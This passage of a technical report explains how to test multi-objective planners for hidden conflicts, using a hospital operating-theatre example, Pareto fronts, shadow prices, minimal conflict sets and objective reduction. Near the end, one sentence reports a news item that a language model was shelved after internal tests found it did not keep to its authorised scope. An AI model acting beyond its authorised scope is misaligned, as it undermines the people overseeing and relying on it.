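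A table corrected in this way gives the exact ends of the front when there are two objectives, but with three it can miss the lowest scores on the front. Suppose a planner has four plans, which score (10, 5, 5), (5, 10, 5), (5, 5, 10) and (8, 8, 1) on three objectives. Optimising each objective alone picks out the first three plans, so the lowest score in the table is 5. But the fourth plan is also on the front, and it scores 1 on the third objective.

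Even a correct payoff table doesn't determine the middle of the front. Three hospitals could all have the table above but different fronts. The original hospital has shared theatres and a front of E + P = 1. The second has almost separate theatres and staff for the two kinds of surgery, and its few shared services produce a front of E¹⁰ + P¹⁰ = 1. The third loses time whenever a theatre switches between emergency and planned surgery. If a share s of the hours is assigned to emergency surgery and the rest to planned surgery, and each kind loses s(1 − s) of the hours to switching, then E = s² and P = (1 − s)², so the front is √E + √P = 1.

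| Hospital | Front | Best plan with E = P | Best E when P is at least 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| costly switching | √E + √P = 1 | 0.25 each | 0.31 |
| shared theatres | E + P = 1 | 0.50 each | 0.80 |
| almost separate | E¹⁰ + P¹⁰ = 1 | 0.93 each | 1.00 |

The almost separate hospital could promise 90 hours a week of each kind of surgery, while the hospital with costly switching could not manage 30 of each.

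### Weights or floors

Testers commonly map the front in one of two ways. The weighted-sum method maximises w·E + (1 − w)·P for a series of weights w between 0 and 1. The floor method, also called the ε-constraint method, maximises one objective while holding the others above a series of floors. For the hospital, testers would find the highest E with P at least 0.1, then at least 0.2, and so on.

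The weighted sum is easy to run but can map the front very poorly. With shared theatres, the best split is s = 1 when the weight on E is 0.51 and s = 0 when it is 0.49. At exactly 0.5, every full week scores the same. A change of 0.02 in the weight therefore moves all 100 theatre hours from one kind of surgery to the other, and no weight makes a 60/40 week the only best plan. Someone adjusting the weight by hand might conclude that no compromise exists. At the almost separate hospital, raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 only changes the plan from about 93 hours of each kind to 95 emergency hours and 91 planned ones. Hayes and colleagues warn that the effect of changing a weight is hard to predict. In their example of a power system, doubling the reward for output may not double the output.

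When switching between the two kinds of surgery reduces output, no weight makes the weighted sum select a mixed plan. The score is w·s² + (1 − w)·(1 − s)², which is always highest at s = 0 or s = 1. At w = 0.5, for example, a week of only one kind of surgery scores 0.5 and an even split scores 0.25. Yet all the mixed plans are on the front, and the hospital will surely need one of them some weeks.

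Maximising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line outwards until it last touches the set of feasible results. The line can touch every part of a front that bulges outwards, but it passes over any hollow, or non-convex part. The floor method can also find plans in the hollows. With a floor of 0.2 on P, it finds the plan with E = 0.31 at the hospital with costly switching.

Using floors takes more computation, because the number of runs multiplies with each added objective. With ten floors on every objective but one, a tester needs ten runs for two objectives and a thousand for four. A floor may also be impossible to meet, although that is useful to find out. The tie-breaking step is still necessary. At the two-site hospital, a planner that maximises E with P at least 0.2 may stop at P = 0.2 when it could have reached P = 1 without lowering E.

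### The price of a floor

The shadow price of a floor is the rate at which the best value of the main objective rises as the tester lowers the floor slightly. At the hospital, a shadow price of 1 means that each planned hour removed from the floor allows one more emergency hour. Many optimisation programs report shadow prices along with the plan.

Suppose the theatres are full (C = 1, u = 1) and P has a floor of 0.2. If s can't exceed 0.6, the best E is 0.6. P is then 0.4, already above the floor, so lowering the floor to 0.19 changes nothing and its shadow price is 0. Without that cap on s, the planner chooses s = 0.8, which gives E = 0.8 and P = 0.2. Lowering the floor to 0.19 now allows E = 0.81, so the shadow price is 1.

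| Floor on P | Best E, s at most 0.6 | Price | Best E, s free | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

A zero price therefore describes only the search that was run, and the tester shouldn't read it as evidence that the objectives are compatible. (At a floor of exactly 0.4, the restricted search has no single price. Lowering the floor gains nothing, but raising it costs one emergency hour for each planned hour, and a program may report any number from 0 to 1.)

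In the restricted search, the limit on s kept E from rising above 0.6. Raising that limit from 0.60 to 0.61 raises E by 0.01. So when lowering a floor slightly gains nothing, the tester should list the limits the plan has reached and ask which will still apply once the planner is in use. The number of staffed theatres probably will still apply, but the managers' habit may not.

Khan, Haubold and colleagues (2026) give engineers similar advice in *Exploiting Pareto-optimal Solutions for Knowledge-Augmented Design and Decision-Making*. If a decision sits at its upper or lower bound in every plan on the front, they suggest relaxing the bound where possible, because a better front may lie beyond it. They treat a decision as fixed if it varies by no more than 2% of its allowed range. This check would flag u, which is 1 along the hospital's whole front, and so point to theatre capacity. It would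 not flag s under the managers' habit, because s takes every value from 0.4 to 0.6 somewhere on that front. That limit can be detected at a single plan by measuring how much relaxing it slightly would improve the plan.

The trade-off between objectives also varies along a front. At the almost separate hospital, a floor of 0.2 on P takes away almost no emergency hours. At a floor of 0.99, each further planned hour takes away about 7.6 emergency hours. Step 3 therefore needs to measure the trade-off at several floors, including the ones people intend to ask for.

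The hospital has to keep the floor on P as a constraint rather than replace it with a weight in a single score. With costly switching, a small rise in P near the floor of 0.2 lowers E by about 1.24 times as much. If the hospital uses that rate as a weight and tells its planner to maximise E + 1.24·P, the plan with E = 0.31 and P = 0.20 scores 0.55, and a week with no emergency surgery scores 1.24. The planner would therefore stop emergency surgery altogether. The rate is correct for small changes around the first plan, but that plan lies on a part of the Pareto front that curves inward, which no weighted sum can reach.

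### Mapping again under different assumptions

A front belongs to a particular set of feasible plans, so it can move when that set changes. To see how much it depends on an assumption, the tester changes one at a time: the range allowed for a decision, a rule, or the kinds of plan that the search can represent. (The mapped front also depends on the strength of the search and on outside conditions such as staff sickness.)

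After each new map, it helps to check whether the old plans are still on the front. When the hospital lets s go outside its range of 0.4 to 0.6, they all are. The old front ran in a straight line from 60 emergency hours and 40 planned ones to 40 emergency hours and 60 planned ones, and the new front extends that line to both extremes. The only change is that the planner can now sacrifice more of one kind of surgery for the other, so a tester who had approved it on the old front would need to reconsider.

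Changing an assumption has the opposite effect at the hospital with costly switching. Its front was calculated on the assumption that every theatre handles the same mix of cases. If managers can reserve half the theatres for emergencies and half for planned surgery, no theatre has to switch, and the best equal plan improves from 25 hours of each to 50. The front moves out to E + P = 1, and new plans dominate every old plan except the two at the ends. Part of the apparent conflict was waste, which the first search could not remove because it did not include plans that reserve theatres.

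Yi and Dean (2016), in *Phenotypic plasticity as an adaptation to a functional trade-off*, bred five populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to grow fast and swim well towards food. In each cycle, the bacteria grew in a rich broth for 11.5 hours. The experimenters then lowered a fine tube of fresh broth into the culture for 30 minutes and used only the cells that swam into the tube to start the next culture. They repeated this for 150 cycles, or roughly 1,650 generations. Growing and swimming both take energy, and a cell has a limited supply.

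In the population that Yi and Dean describe in most detail, swimming towards food improved greatly during the first two weeks while growth rates hardly changed, so no trade-off was visible. From week 2 to week 7, growth slowed as swimming continued to improve. Yi and Dean fitted a straight line to bacteria sampled in weeks 5 to 7 and treated it as the Pareto front. The line explained 93% of the variation, although this fell to 55% when they left out one unusual sample. The other four populations gave a similar line. All five approached the point on the line that Yi and Dean had predicted would be best for survival in their experiment.

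In week 8, populations moved beyond the line, growing much faster while remaining strong swimmers. Earlier improvements had made the cells swim faster at nearly all times, which took energy from growth. The new bacteria swam more slowly while growing quickly, then sped up as growth slowed, shortly before the tube arrived. In one such strain, Yi and Dean traced the change in timing to a mutation that replaced a single amino acid in a protein controlling movement.

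Energy was still limited, and a cell still could not spend the same unit on both growth and swimming, but the line had described only bacteria that used one strategy throughout the cycle. The agreement among the five populations showed that the line was repeatable, but not that it was final, because none of them had yet found the other strategy. Similarly, a tester who has run the same search five times learns more from a search that can represent a new kind of plan, such as one that varies with the hour or the theatre, than from a sixth repetition.

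### Curvature as a measure of conflict

*LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* sums up a front in one number, its curvature. The procedure sorts the points on the front by the first objective, rescales both objectives to run from 0 to 1, joins neighbouring points with straight segments, and averages the angle by which the path turns at each point. On four standard test problems, the average was 0.03° for ZDT1, 0.9° for BNH, 4.2° for Kursawe and 4.6° for OSY. The paper treats the first two as low-conflict cases and the last two as high-conflict cases.

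This measure ranks the three hospitals in the wrong order. The straight front for shared theatres has an average angle of 0°, so its one-for-one exchange appears to be the mildest conflict of the three. The other two fronts each turn through almost 90° between their ends. With 100 evenly spaced points, both average about 0.9°, so they appear equally conflicted, even though one of those hospitals can provide 93 hours of each kind of surgery and the other only 25. The measure can't distinguish them because it ignores the direction of the turn, so an outward bulge counts the same as a hollow.

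The average also depends heavily on how many points the tester uses. ZDT1's front is f₂ = 1 − √f₁, with both objectives minimised. Two thousand points, evenly spaced in f₁, give the reported average of 0.0311°. Twelve points on the same curve give 4.6°, which would be about the same as OSY's score. Scores are therefore comparable only between fronts with the same number and spacing of points.

The conflict in ZDT1 is also not small by the definition used here. Each quantity is at its worst when the other is at its best, and the most balanced plan leaves each 38% of its range short of its best value. This shortfall is a more direct measure than curvature of what people would lose. For the hospitals, it is 75% with costly switching, 50% with shared theatres and 7% when they are almost separate. Curvature was still a reasonable choice for *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning*, which aimed to find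 problems that require fine distinctions between trade-offs.

A related idea is the knee, a plan on the front where a small gain on any objective would require a large loss on another. Giovannelli and colleagues review a method that looks for a knee by drawing lines from a plan to the two ends of the front and measuring the angle between them. Adding more points to the map doesn't change this angle. At the almost separate hospital, the lines from the balanced plan meet at about 98°. With shared theatres they meet at 180°, because the front is straight.

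Giovannelli and colleagues caution that many methods return a plan from the middle of the front whether or not it is really a knee. They propose looking at the largest exchange rate in the immediate neighbourhood of each plan and choosing the plan where that rate is smallest. With shared theatres the rate is 1 everywhere, so no plan stands out, which is the right answer. (Their method works through weighted sums and needs the front to be well behaved, so it wouldn't help with the hollow front of the hospital with costly switching.)

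A knee is often a sensible plan, but it can make a conflict look milder than it is. If the almost separate hospital runs at its knee, with 93 hours of each kind of surgery, the two departments may never have reason to argue. But adding six hours of planned surgery, to reach 99, would cut emergency surgery by 14 hours, to 79.

### Gaps in the front

A map of the front often has gaps where there are no plans. According to Khan and colleagues, a gap has one of three causes: the search missed the plans that belong there, the rules make them infeasible, or they are feasible but other plans dominate them. The cause matters because the missing plans may include the compromise that people want.

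Suppose the hospital must keep a second trauma team on standby, which takes 20 of the 100 theatre hours, whenever more than half the used hours go to emergencies. If emergencies get half or less, the front is still E + P = 1. If they get more, E + P can reach only 0.8. A plan with more than 50 emergency hours must therefore have fewer than 30 planned hours, and no plan on the front has between 30 and 50 planned hours. Raising emergency surgery from 50 hours to 51 cuts planned surgery from 50 to 29.

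Shadow prices don't reveal this drop. With a floor of 0.4 on P, the best plan is 50 hours of each, and lowering the floor slightly changes nothing, so the shadow price is 0. But lowering the floor to 0.2 raises E to 0.6. If the floor method returns the same plan for several neighbouring floors, such as 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, that is a warning sign of such a drop.

To find the cause of a gap, Khan and colleagues first search again, aiming at its middle. If this search finds feasible plans that no known plan dominates, the original search had stopped too early. If it finds none, they search once more without the constraints. If plans now appear in the gap, the constraints had ruled them out. At the hospital, removing the standby rule makes a week with 60 emergency hours and 40 planned ones possible, so the rule caused the gap. If the gap stays empty even without constraints, they conclude that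 other plans dominate any plans there.

That last conclusion is reached by elimination, so it depends on how thorough the extra searches are. To speed up those searches, Khan and colleagues fix any decision that was the same in all the known plans. They also calculate some of the other decisions from relationships found in those plans, and keep the rest within the ranges already seen. If none of the hospital's known plans uses weekend lists, the new searches will exclude them, even if weekend lists would fill the gap. So before a tester accepts a gap as real, at least one search aimed at it should leave every decision free. Removing the rules one at a time is also worthwhile, because removing them all at once doesn't show which one caused the gap.

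The definition of a gap also needs care. Khan and colleagues describe each plan by its relative position on the front, and count a gap when two neighbours are further apart than twice the standard deviation of the distances between pairs of plans. If that means all pairs, and the plans are otherwise spread fairly evenly, a gap would have to cover nearly half the front to count, which is larger than most gaps that would matter to a hospital.

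### Correlations and frontiers compared

Few researchers have tested correlation and front mapping side by side. One comparison comes from ecology, where planners want to know which of a landscape's services, such as storing carbon and growing crops, compete with each other. Vallet, Locatelli and colleagues (2018), in *Relationships between ecosystem services*, studied six services in the watershed of the Reventazón river in Costa Rica, estimating each from land-use maps with a program called InVEST. They compared correlations between the services, over space and over time, with production possibility frontiers, which is what economists call Pareto fronts between two outputs. Each frontier shows the most of one service that the landscape can provide at each level of the other.

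Both the kind of relationship found between services and its strength could change with the method used. The frontier was the most sensitive method for detecting a relationship. Unlike the correlations, it also showed how intense each trade-off was and which land-use patterns were efficient.

This supports mapping the front, but it isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods, because they used different landscapes. Vallet and colleagues calculated the correlations from four observed patterns of land use and drew the frontiers from 32 simulated ones. A conference abstract on an earlier version of the work, *Ecosystem service tradeoffs and ecological-economic production possibilities frontier* (2016), describes the simulated patterns as contrasting. They varied in the proportions of the different land uses and in whether each was clustered or scattered at random, with limits on the slope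 and altitude at which some could occur. Some of the frontier's greater sensitivity may therefore come from this wider range of landscapes, just as freeing s changed the hospital's correlation from 0.90 to −0.14. The frontiers may also understate what the land could provide, since they are the outer edge of 32 scenarios and a search for the best landscape might have gone beyond them.

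## Finding conflicts among three or more objectives

Suppose a hospital has two operating theatres and three operations due at nine o'clock. It can do any two of them at that time, but not all three, so a tester who checked every pair would find no conflict.

One way to find conflicts among three or more objectives is to turn each objective into a goal, which a plan either meets or fails to meet, and then find out which sets of goals a single plan can meet. Mapping one front for all the objectives would also show the conflicts, but it often takes more computation because the number of runs multiplies with every objective added.

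### Minimal conflicts and minimal corrections

The three operations form a minimal unsolvable subset, {A, B, C}, just as emergency surgery, planned surgery and training did in the earlier example. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) pairs this idea with the minimal correction set, a set of goals whose removal allows a plan to meet all the others, when removing only part of the set would not. Here the minimal correction sets are {A}, {B} and {C}, since postponing any one operation resolves the conflict.

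If a fourth operation, D, is also due at nine and needs the same surgeon as A, there are three minimal unsolvable subsets: {A, D}, because of the surgeon, and {A, B, C} and {B, C, D}, because of the theatres. {A, B, D} is also unsolvable, but it isn't minimal, because A and D still clash without B.

With two theatres and four operations, at least two operations have to move. The minimal correction sets are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, D} and {C, D}. Postponing B and C doesn't work, because the surgeon would still have to do A and D at once.

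Each list determines the other. A correction has to remove at least one goal from every minimal unsolvable subset, since any subset left intact would still be unsolvable. Removing one from each is also enough, because any unsolvable set contains a minimal one. A hitting set is a set that shares a member with every set in a collection, so the minimal correction sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal unsolvable subsets. {A, B} is one example. Removing A breaks up {A, D} and {A, B, C}, and removing B breaks up {B, C, D}.

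### Searching for every conflict

Ten goals form 45 pairs but 1,023 non-empty sets. If each run of the planner takes ten minutes, testing every pair takes seven and a half hours and testing every set takes about a week.

The tester can usually avoid most of those runs. A plan that meets a set of goals also meets every smaller set drawn from it, so one successful run with all ten goals settles all 1,023 sets. If that run fails, the tester can work down from it:

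1. Run the planner with all the goals. If it finds a plan, stop.
2. Shrink the failed set. Take out one goal at a time and run the planner on the rest. If it still fails, leave that goal out; if it succeeds, put the goal back. The goals left at the end form a minimal unsolvable subset.
3. List the minimal hitting sets of all the conflicts found so far. Remove each in turn and run the planner on the remaining goals.
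4. If one of these runs fails, shrink that failed set as in step 2. If they all succeed, the tester has found every conflict and every correction.

The planner's first run, on all four operations, fails. It also fails on {B, C, D}, so A stays out. Removing any one of B, C and D then leaves two operations that the hospital can do, so {B, C, D} is the first conflict. Removing B breaks this conflict, but the planner fails on the remaining {A, C, D}, which shrinks to the second conflict, {A, D}. Removing D breaks both conflicts, but the planner then fails on {A, B, C}, which is the third. The planner succeeds with each of the five ways of breaking all three conflicts, so the search is complete.

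This takes 11 runs, compared with 15 for testing every set. The saving is much larger when there are many goals and few conflicts. With ten goals and a single three-way conflict, the procedure needs at most 14 runs. No method is quick in the worst case, because the list of conflicts is long. If ten operations are due at once in four theatres, each of the 252 sets of five is a minimal unsolvable subset.

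Some conflicts are visible before the planner runs. *CACTUS* (Das and Endert, 2021), a tool for people who specify objectives for classifiers, separates conflicts that software can find in the specification from those that appear only after training. In the hospital, the surgeon's rota is enough to show that A and D clash.

If the planner finds a plan, the goals are compatible, as long as the model of the hospital is right, but a run that times out doesn't show whether they conflict. A weak planner can therefore produce false conflicts in this test, whereas weak planning hid a real conflict in the hospital's past records. Unless the planner can prove that no plan exists, the tester should record the set of goals as unresolved and give it a longer run.

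*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) gives an example in which checking only pairs of objectives would miss half the conflicts. Two trucks with three units of fuel each have to deliver packages, and the user has eleven wishes, such as a delivery to a particular house or the use of the same truck for two packages. Of the ten minimal unsolvable subsets, five are pairs, four contain three wishes and one contains four.

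No plan can deliver package 1 to the green house, deliver package 3 to the orange house, and carry packages 2 and 3 in the same truck. A tester who checked only pairs could still approve a list of eight wishes that includes these three, because every pair on the list is compatible. Given all ten conflicts, a plan can satisfy at most seven wishes.

### Choosing the thresholds

An objective such as theatre hours can be met to different degrees, so the tester has to choose a minimum level for each objective before searching the sets for conflicts. These minimums affect both whether a conflict appears and how many objectives it involves.

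Suppose the hospital sets the same floor for emergency surgery, planned surgery and training, and all three share a normal week's capacity of 1. With floors of 0.33, a single plan can meet all three. With floors of 0.34, a plan can meet any two but not all three. With floors above 0.5, every pair conflicts.

The 19 solutions from Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues, described earlier, change in the same way. At a threshold of 50, they show the three-way conflict that the pairwise correlations missed. (Recalculated from the printed scores, those correlations are −0.41, −0.23 and −0.26 rather than the printed −0.30, −0.33 and −0.33, but they are still too weak to raise an alarm.)

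To find such patterns, Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues mark each score as good or bad against a threshold and count the solutions with each combination of marks. At a threshold of 50, six of the 19 solutions are bad only on the first objective, seven only on the second and four only on the third. The other two are good only on the second objective, so none is good on all three. Having no solutions that are good on every objective, and solutions spread across the other combinations, indicates a trade-off. If some solutions are good on every objective, the researchers suggest raising the threshold until trade-offs appear.

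Doing this for every whole-number threshold gives the following results, treating the 19 solutions as the only feasible plans.

| Every score must exceed | Minimal unsolvable subsets | Minimal correction sets |
|---|---|---|
| 49 or less | none | none needed |
| 50 to 86 | {1, 2, 3} | {1}, {2} or {3} |
| 87 to 90 | {1, 2} | {1} or {2} |
| 91 to 96 | {1, 2} and {1, 3} | {1}, or {2, 3} |
| 97 or 98 | every pair | any two |

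Checking pairs of objectives reveals no conflict at any threshold up to 86. At 87, objectives 1 and 2 conflict with each other, so giving up objective 3 no longer resolves the conflict.

The table doesn't show how serious each conflict is. At a threshold of 50, the solution with scores 85, 57 and 50 misses by one point. At 80, the same solution is still the best compromise, judged by its lowest score, but it falls more than 30 points short. A slightly better search might remove the conflict at 50, but removing the one at 80 would take a very different solution.

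A tester can measure the margin by multiplying all the floors in a set by the same factor and finding the largest factor at which a plan can still meet them all. If emergency surgery, planned surgery and training each have a floor of 0.3, any two floors could rise by 67%, but all three together could rise by only 11%. The hospital passes whether the floors are tested in pairs or all together, but its managers need the 11% figure when someone proposes a higher target.

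### When an objective looks redundant

Every extra objective doubles the number of sets, so testers are tempted to shorten the list. Researchers call this objective reduction. Yuan, Ong and colleagues write in *Objective Reduction in Many-Objective Optimization* that removing redundant objectives eases several difficulties of a long list, including heavy computation and the problem of displaying the Pareto front.

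Brockhoff and Zitzler (2007) asked whether all the objectives in a problem are necessary. Their theory, which *Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2009) sets out in general form, defines "conflict" differently from the rest of this report. A plan x is at least as good as a plan y on a set of objectives if it is at least as good on each objective in the set. Two sets conflict if, for some pair of plans, x is at least as good as y on one set but not on the other. If a shorter list of objectives does not conflict with the full list, using the shorter list leaves every comparison between plans unchanged.

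Suppose the hospital records emergency output E, planned output P and the share of hours used, u. At normal capacity, u equals E + P. A plan that is at least as good as another on E and P is also at least as good on u, so the hospital can drop u without changing any comparison. It can't drop P, because a full week split 60/40 between emergency and planned surgery is at least as good as a 40/60 week on E and u but worse on P. Correlation would not have reliably shown that u can be dropped and P can't, because P and u have a correlation of 0.97 in the hospital's full record.

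An exact match between the lists is rare in practice, so *Dimensionality Reduction in Multiobjective Optimization with (Partial) Dominance Structure Preservation* (2006) also describes a version with a tolerance, called partial preservation. For each pair in which x is at least as good as y on the short list, the tester finds the largest amount by which x is worse than y on any dropped objective. The largest of these amounts across all pairs is the error, δ. The tester accepts the short list if δ is below a chosen limit.

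The error depends on which plans the tester compares. Among the hospital's past plans, in which the split s stayed between 0.4 and 0.6, dropping P gives a δ of 0.2, or 20 theatre hours, which a lenient tester might accept. If the planner can choose any split, δ rises to 1, because a week with no planned surgery then counts as at least as good as a week with only planned surgery. A δ calculated from past plans can therefore be far too low for a planner that will choose very different ones.

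Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues recommend a check that catches this error. Before ignoring an objective that hardly varies, they remove it from the search, run the search again and see how much it varies in the new solutions. If the hospital removes P, the planner maximises E and u by giving every hour to emergencies, and planned surgery falls to zero. If several plans had tied on E and u, the tester should have looked for the one with the lowest P, because the planner could have chosen any of them.

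Software for finding redundant objectives makes mistakes too. *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* tested five reduction algorithms. They did best on a standard benchmark in which several objectives are linearly dependent, which makes the essential ones easy to identify. They did worse on problems where the redundancy was harder to detect. In one test, an algorithm based on the tolerance idea returned solutions with values up to about 3.5, although the true front lies between 0 and 1. Three of the others missed a large part of the front.

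Even dropping an objective that exactly duplicates another can change what a planner does. Suppose the hospital's score gives a weight of 0.4 to planned hours, 0.3 to emergency hours and 0.3 to urgent patients treated, and that the number of urgent patients is always proportional to emergency hours. If the last two are measured on the same scale, emergencies have a combined weight of 0.6, so a planner with shared theatres gives them every hour. If someone deletes the patient count as redundant and leaves the other weights alone, emergencies have a weight of 0.3 against 0.4 for planned hours, and the planner gives them no hours. The deletion doesn't change the Pareto front. *Consequences of dropping nonessential objectives* (1999) examines how such deletions affect decision methods when the objectives are linear.

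People may also keep judging plans by an objective that the planner no longer has. *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization* uses the term "hidden objectives" for those that the decision maker uses to judge solutions but the search does not optimise. It is safer to reduce the number of objectives after the search. *Offline and Online Objective Reduction in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2007) distinguishes reduction during the search from reduction at the decision stage, when people are choosing among plans already found and the planner has at least taken every objective into account. Before deployment, a tester can leave a redundant objective off a chart but should keep measuring it.

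### Explaining conflicts to the people who must resolve them

A long list of conflicts is hard to read and act on, so planning software can instead answer questions about a particular plan. Suppose the hospital's plan includes operations B and C, and someone asks why A is missing. The software looks for conflicts between A and goals the plan already meets. It finds {A, B, C} and answers that A can't be added while both B and C stay. If the person asks how to include A, the software looks at the correction sets that don't remove A, which are {B, D} and {C, D}. Since D is already missing, the answer is to postpone either B or C.

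Eifler and Hoffmann tried such explanations on six planning researchers, using the delivery example. Each wish was worth one to three points, and participants had up to ten attempts to choose wishes that would earn as many points as possible. Only three of the six could ask why a plan left out a wish. All three reached 9 points, out of a stated maximum of 14, and needed 6.3 attempts on average. Of the three without explanations, one gave up after five attempts, and the other two used all ten and averaged 8.5 points.

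The difference is in the hoped-for direction, but Eifler and Hoffmann acknowledge that six participants are too few to establish it. The participants were also colleagues who already knew the method. Their complaints may be more useful than their scores. Almost all of them began with a set of wishes that no plan could satisfy, but the software could answer questions only about an existing plan. Most wanted to be able to ask why their selection had failed.

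The later system of Fouilhé and colleagues can answer that question. They recruited 131 people online and asked them to plan a parent's afternoon, again for points. The task had 19 goals, with 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal corrections. Nineteen goals form only 171 pairs, so at least 53 of the conflicts involved three or more goals. Sixty-five people chose questions from a menu and received standard answers. The other 66 could type questions to a language model, which passed them to the same conflict-finding software and put the results into ordinary sentences.

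| | Menu | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached 27 | 9 of 65 | 10 of 66 |
| Questions asked per person | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The small difference in scores was not statistically significant. People who used the language model rated the explanations as more helpful, and those who asked it more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33). The menu group showed no such pattern. The correlation doesn't show that asking questions improved the scores, since more motivated people may have both asked more and tried harder. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of the typed questions and found that the system had interpreted 91 correctly. They did not measure whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate.

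Both groups received explanations, so the study can't show how much explanations help, though Fouilhé and colleagues cite an earlier study that found them better than none. It does show that people can have the conflicts available and still not resolve them well. The software had calculated every conflict and correction in advance, but about 85% of participants failed to find the best combination within 15 minutes. The software was not given the point value of each goal, because the points stood in for preferences that people find hard to state. If a hospital can put values on its goals, a program can search the correction sets for the one that gives up the least value. People then only have to judge whether they can accept the loss.

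### Priorities that change from place to place

Some planners rank their objectives instead of giving them floors. In a lexicographic order, the planner does as well as it can on the first objective and uses each later objective only to choose among plans that tie on all the earlier ones. The order may depend on the context, so a car might put pedestrian safety first in a city and travel time first on a motorway. Orders that each work well alone can still conflict with one another.

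Suppose one of the hospital's operating theatres needs different equipment for emergency and planned surgery. When the theatre is set up for planned surgery, the rules put readiness for emergencies first, so the planner has staff convert it. When it is set up for emergencies, the rules put keeping planned surgery on time first, so the planner has staff convert it back. Staff move equipment all day and no operation takes place, although either rule alone would lead to one.

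Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025), in *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, developed a check for such loops in planners that have a final goal, such as delivering a package. Their method first computes a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere. It then combines these into one policy that takes each state's action from the policy for that state's context. They consider the combined policy to have a conflict if it has no chance of reaching the goal from at least one state.

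To find those states, the check gives the goal a value of 1 and every other state 0. It repeatedly passes value back, at a discount, to each state whose chosen action can lead to a state with a positive value. Any state still at 0 when the values settle can't reach the goal. In the theatre example, each set-up leads only to the other, so both stay at 0. The computation grows at most with the square of the number of states.

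A second procedure tries to repair the policy. The designer must rank the contexts, and the procedure starts with the lowest-ranked context involved in the conflict. It replans that context and any below it, keeping the actions in higher-ranked contexts fixed. If the conflict remains, it includes the next context up and tries again. In the theatre example, if readiness for emergencies ranks higher, the planner still converts the theatre to the emergency set-up. When it replans the other context, converting the theatre back makes no progress, so it can start an operation instead.

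Rustagi and colleagues tested this in simulations of an underwater robot collecting samples, a warehouse robot and a taxi, each with three objectives and three contexts. The table gives averages over 100 trials in five versions of each task. In the last column, the planner had to use ten examples of expert behaviour to infer where each context applied.

| Task | Conflicts before repair | Goal reached before repair | Goal reached after repair | After repair, contexts inferred |
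|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot | 19.8% | 88.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Warehouse robot | 34.2% | 83% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Taxi | 6.7% | 95.2% | 100% | 62.8% |

In a test in a mock warehouse, a real robot reached its goal with the repair but not without it.

The repaired policies had no conflicts in any of these simulations, including those in the last column. Yet the taxi with inferred contexts reached its goal in only 62.8% of trials. This is possible because the definition requires only a nonzero chance of reaching the goal, so a policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from some state can still pass. A tester should calculate the chance of success from each state and set a minimum for it.

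The guarantee that the repair will work also assumes that a conflict-free policy exists under the given ranking of contexts. If the procedure tries every context without success, it still returns its last policy, so the tester has to look at the final check before accepting the result. A policy that always reaches the goal may still do badly on the other objectives along the way. In the operating theatre, the check would confirm that operations take place, but it would not show how long the planned patients had waited.

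## Pushing plans to their extremes

The hospital's two outputs improved together for years because its planner never eliminated all the waste in the operating theatres. In a strength test, the tester eliminates that waste before deployment by making the planner search harder in stages, and records what happens to every objective at each stage.

### The procedure

1. Hold the outside conditions fixed, so that any change in the results comes from the planner.
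2. Starting with a weak search, maximise each objective alone. Then maximise the joint score that the planner will use after deployment.
3. For each winning plan, record every objective, including quantities that the score leaves out.
4. Ask people who know the work to read the winning plan itself.
5. Make the planner stronger and repeat, until it is well beyond the strength it will have in use.

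There are four ways to make a planner stronger. More search lets it compare more draft timetables. Finer actions let it move ten-minute slots instead of half-day lists. Better information, such as accurate operation lengths, lets it book theatres more tightly. A wider action range lets it choose splits that managers never tried. At the hospital, the first three would mostly raise u, the share of theatre hours in use, and the fourth lets s, the share of those hours that goes to emergencies, vary more freely. Increasing them one at a time shows which one exposes a conflict. It then helps to increase them all together, because some plans need two of them at once.

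The table shows the test for emergency output E alone, at normal capacity (C = 1).

| Step | Limits on the planner | E | P | Unbooked hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u = 0.5, s at most 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | u = 0.7, s at most 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 3 | u = 1, s at most 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | u = 1, s at most 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 5 | u = 1, s free | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

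Both outputs double over the first three steps. After that the theatres are full, and each further emergency hour takes one from planned surgery. Planned output P is below its floor of 0.40 at every step except the third, but the cause changes. At steps 1 and 2 the theatres are partly idle, so better planning would help. At steps 4 and 5 the planner has given the hours to emergencies. The last column shows that staff lose the last of their unbooked time earlier, by step 3, even though both listed outputs are at or above their floors at that step.

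Maximising P alone does the reverse and ends with no emergency surgery. If the planner maximises the joint score, 0.6·E + 0.4·P, it chooses the same five plans as before, and the score rises from 0.26 to 0.36, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.60. Someone who watched only the score would see steady improvement up to the week with no planned surgery. If the planner has to keep P at 0.40 or more, it stops at the plan in step 3, however wide the range of s is.

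Developers of language models also have to evaluate more than how much a system gets done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave up less easily on hard tasks but fell short in internal tests of whether it kept to its authorised scope.

### Reading the curves

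The tester plots each objective against the planner's strength. A curve that rises and then falls has a turning point, where the gains from removing waste no longer make up for the losses to a competing objective. The size of the drop after this point matters more than the height of the peak. In the table, P peaks at step 3 and loses 20 theatre hours at step 4, four times the loss the hospital said it would consider serious. If a curve falls from the first step, there was too little slack to hide the conflict, even in a weak search.

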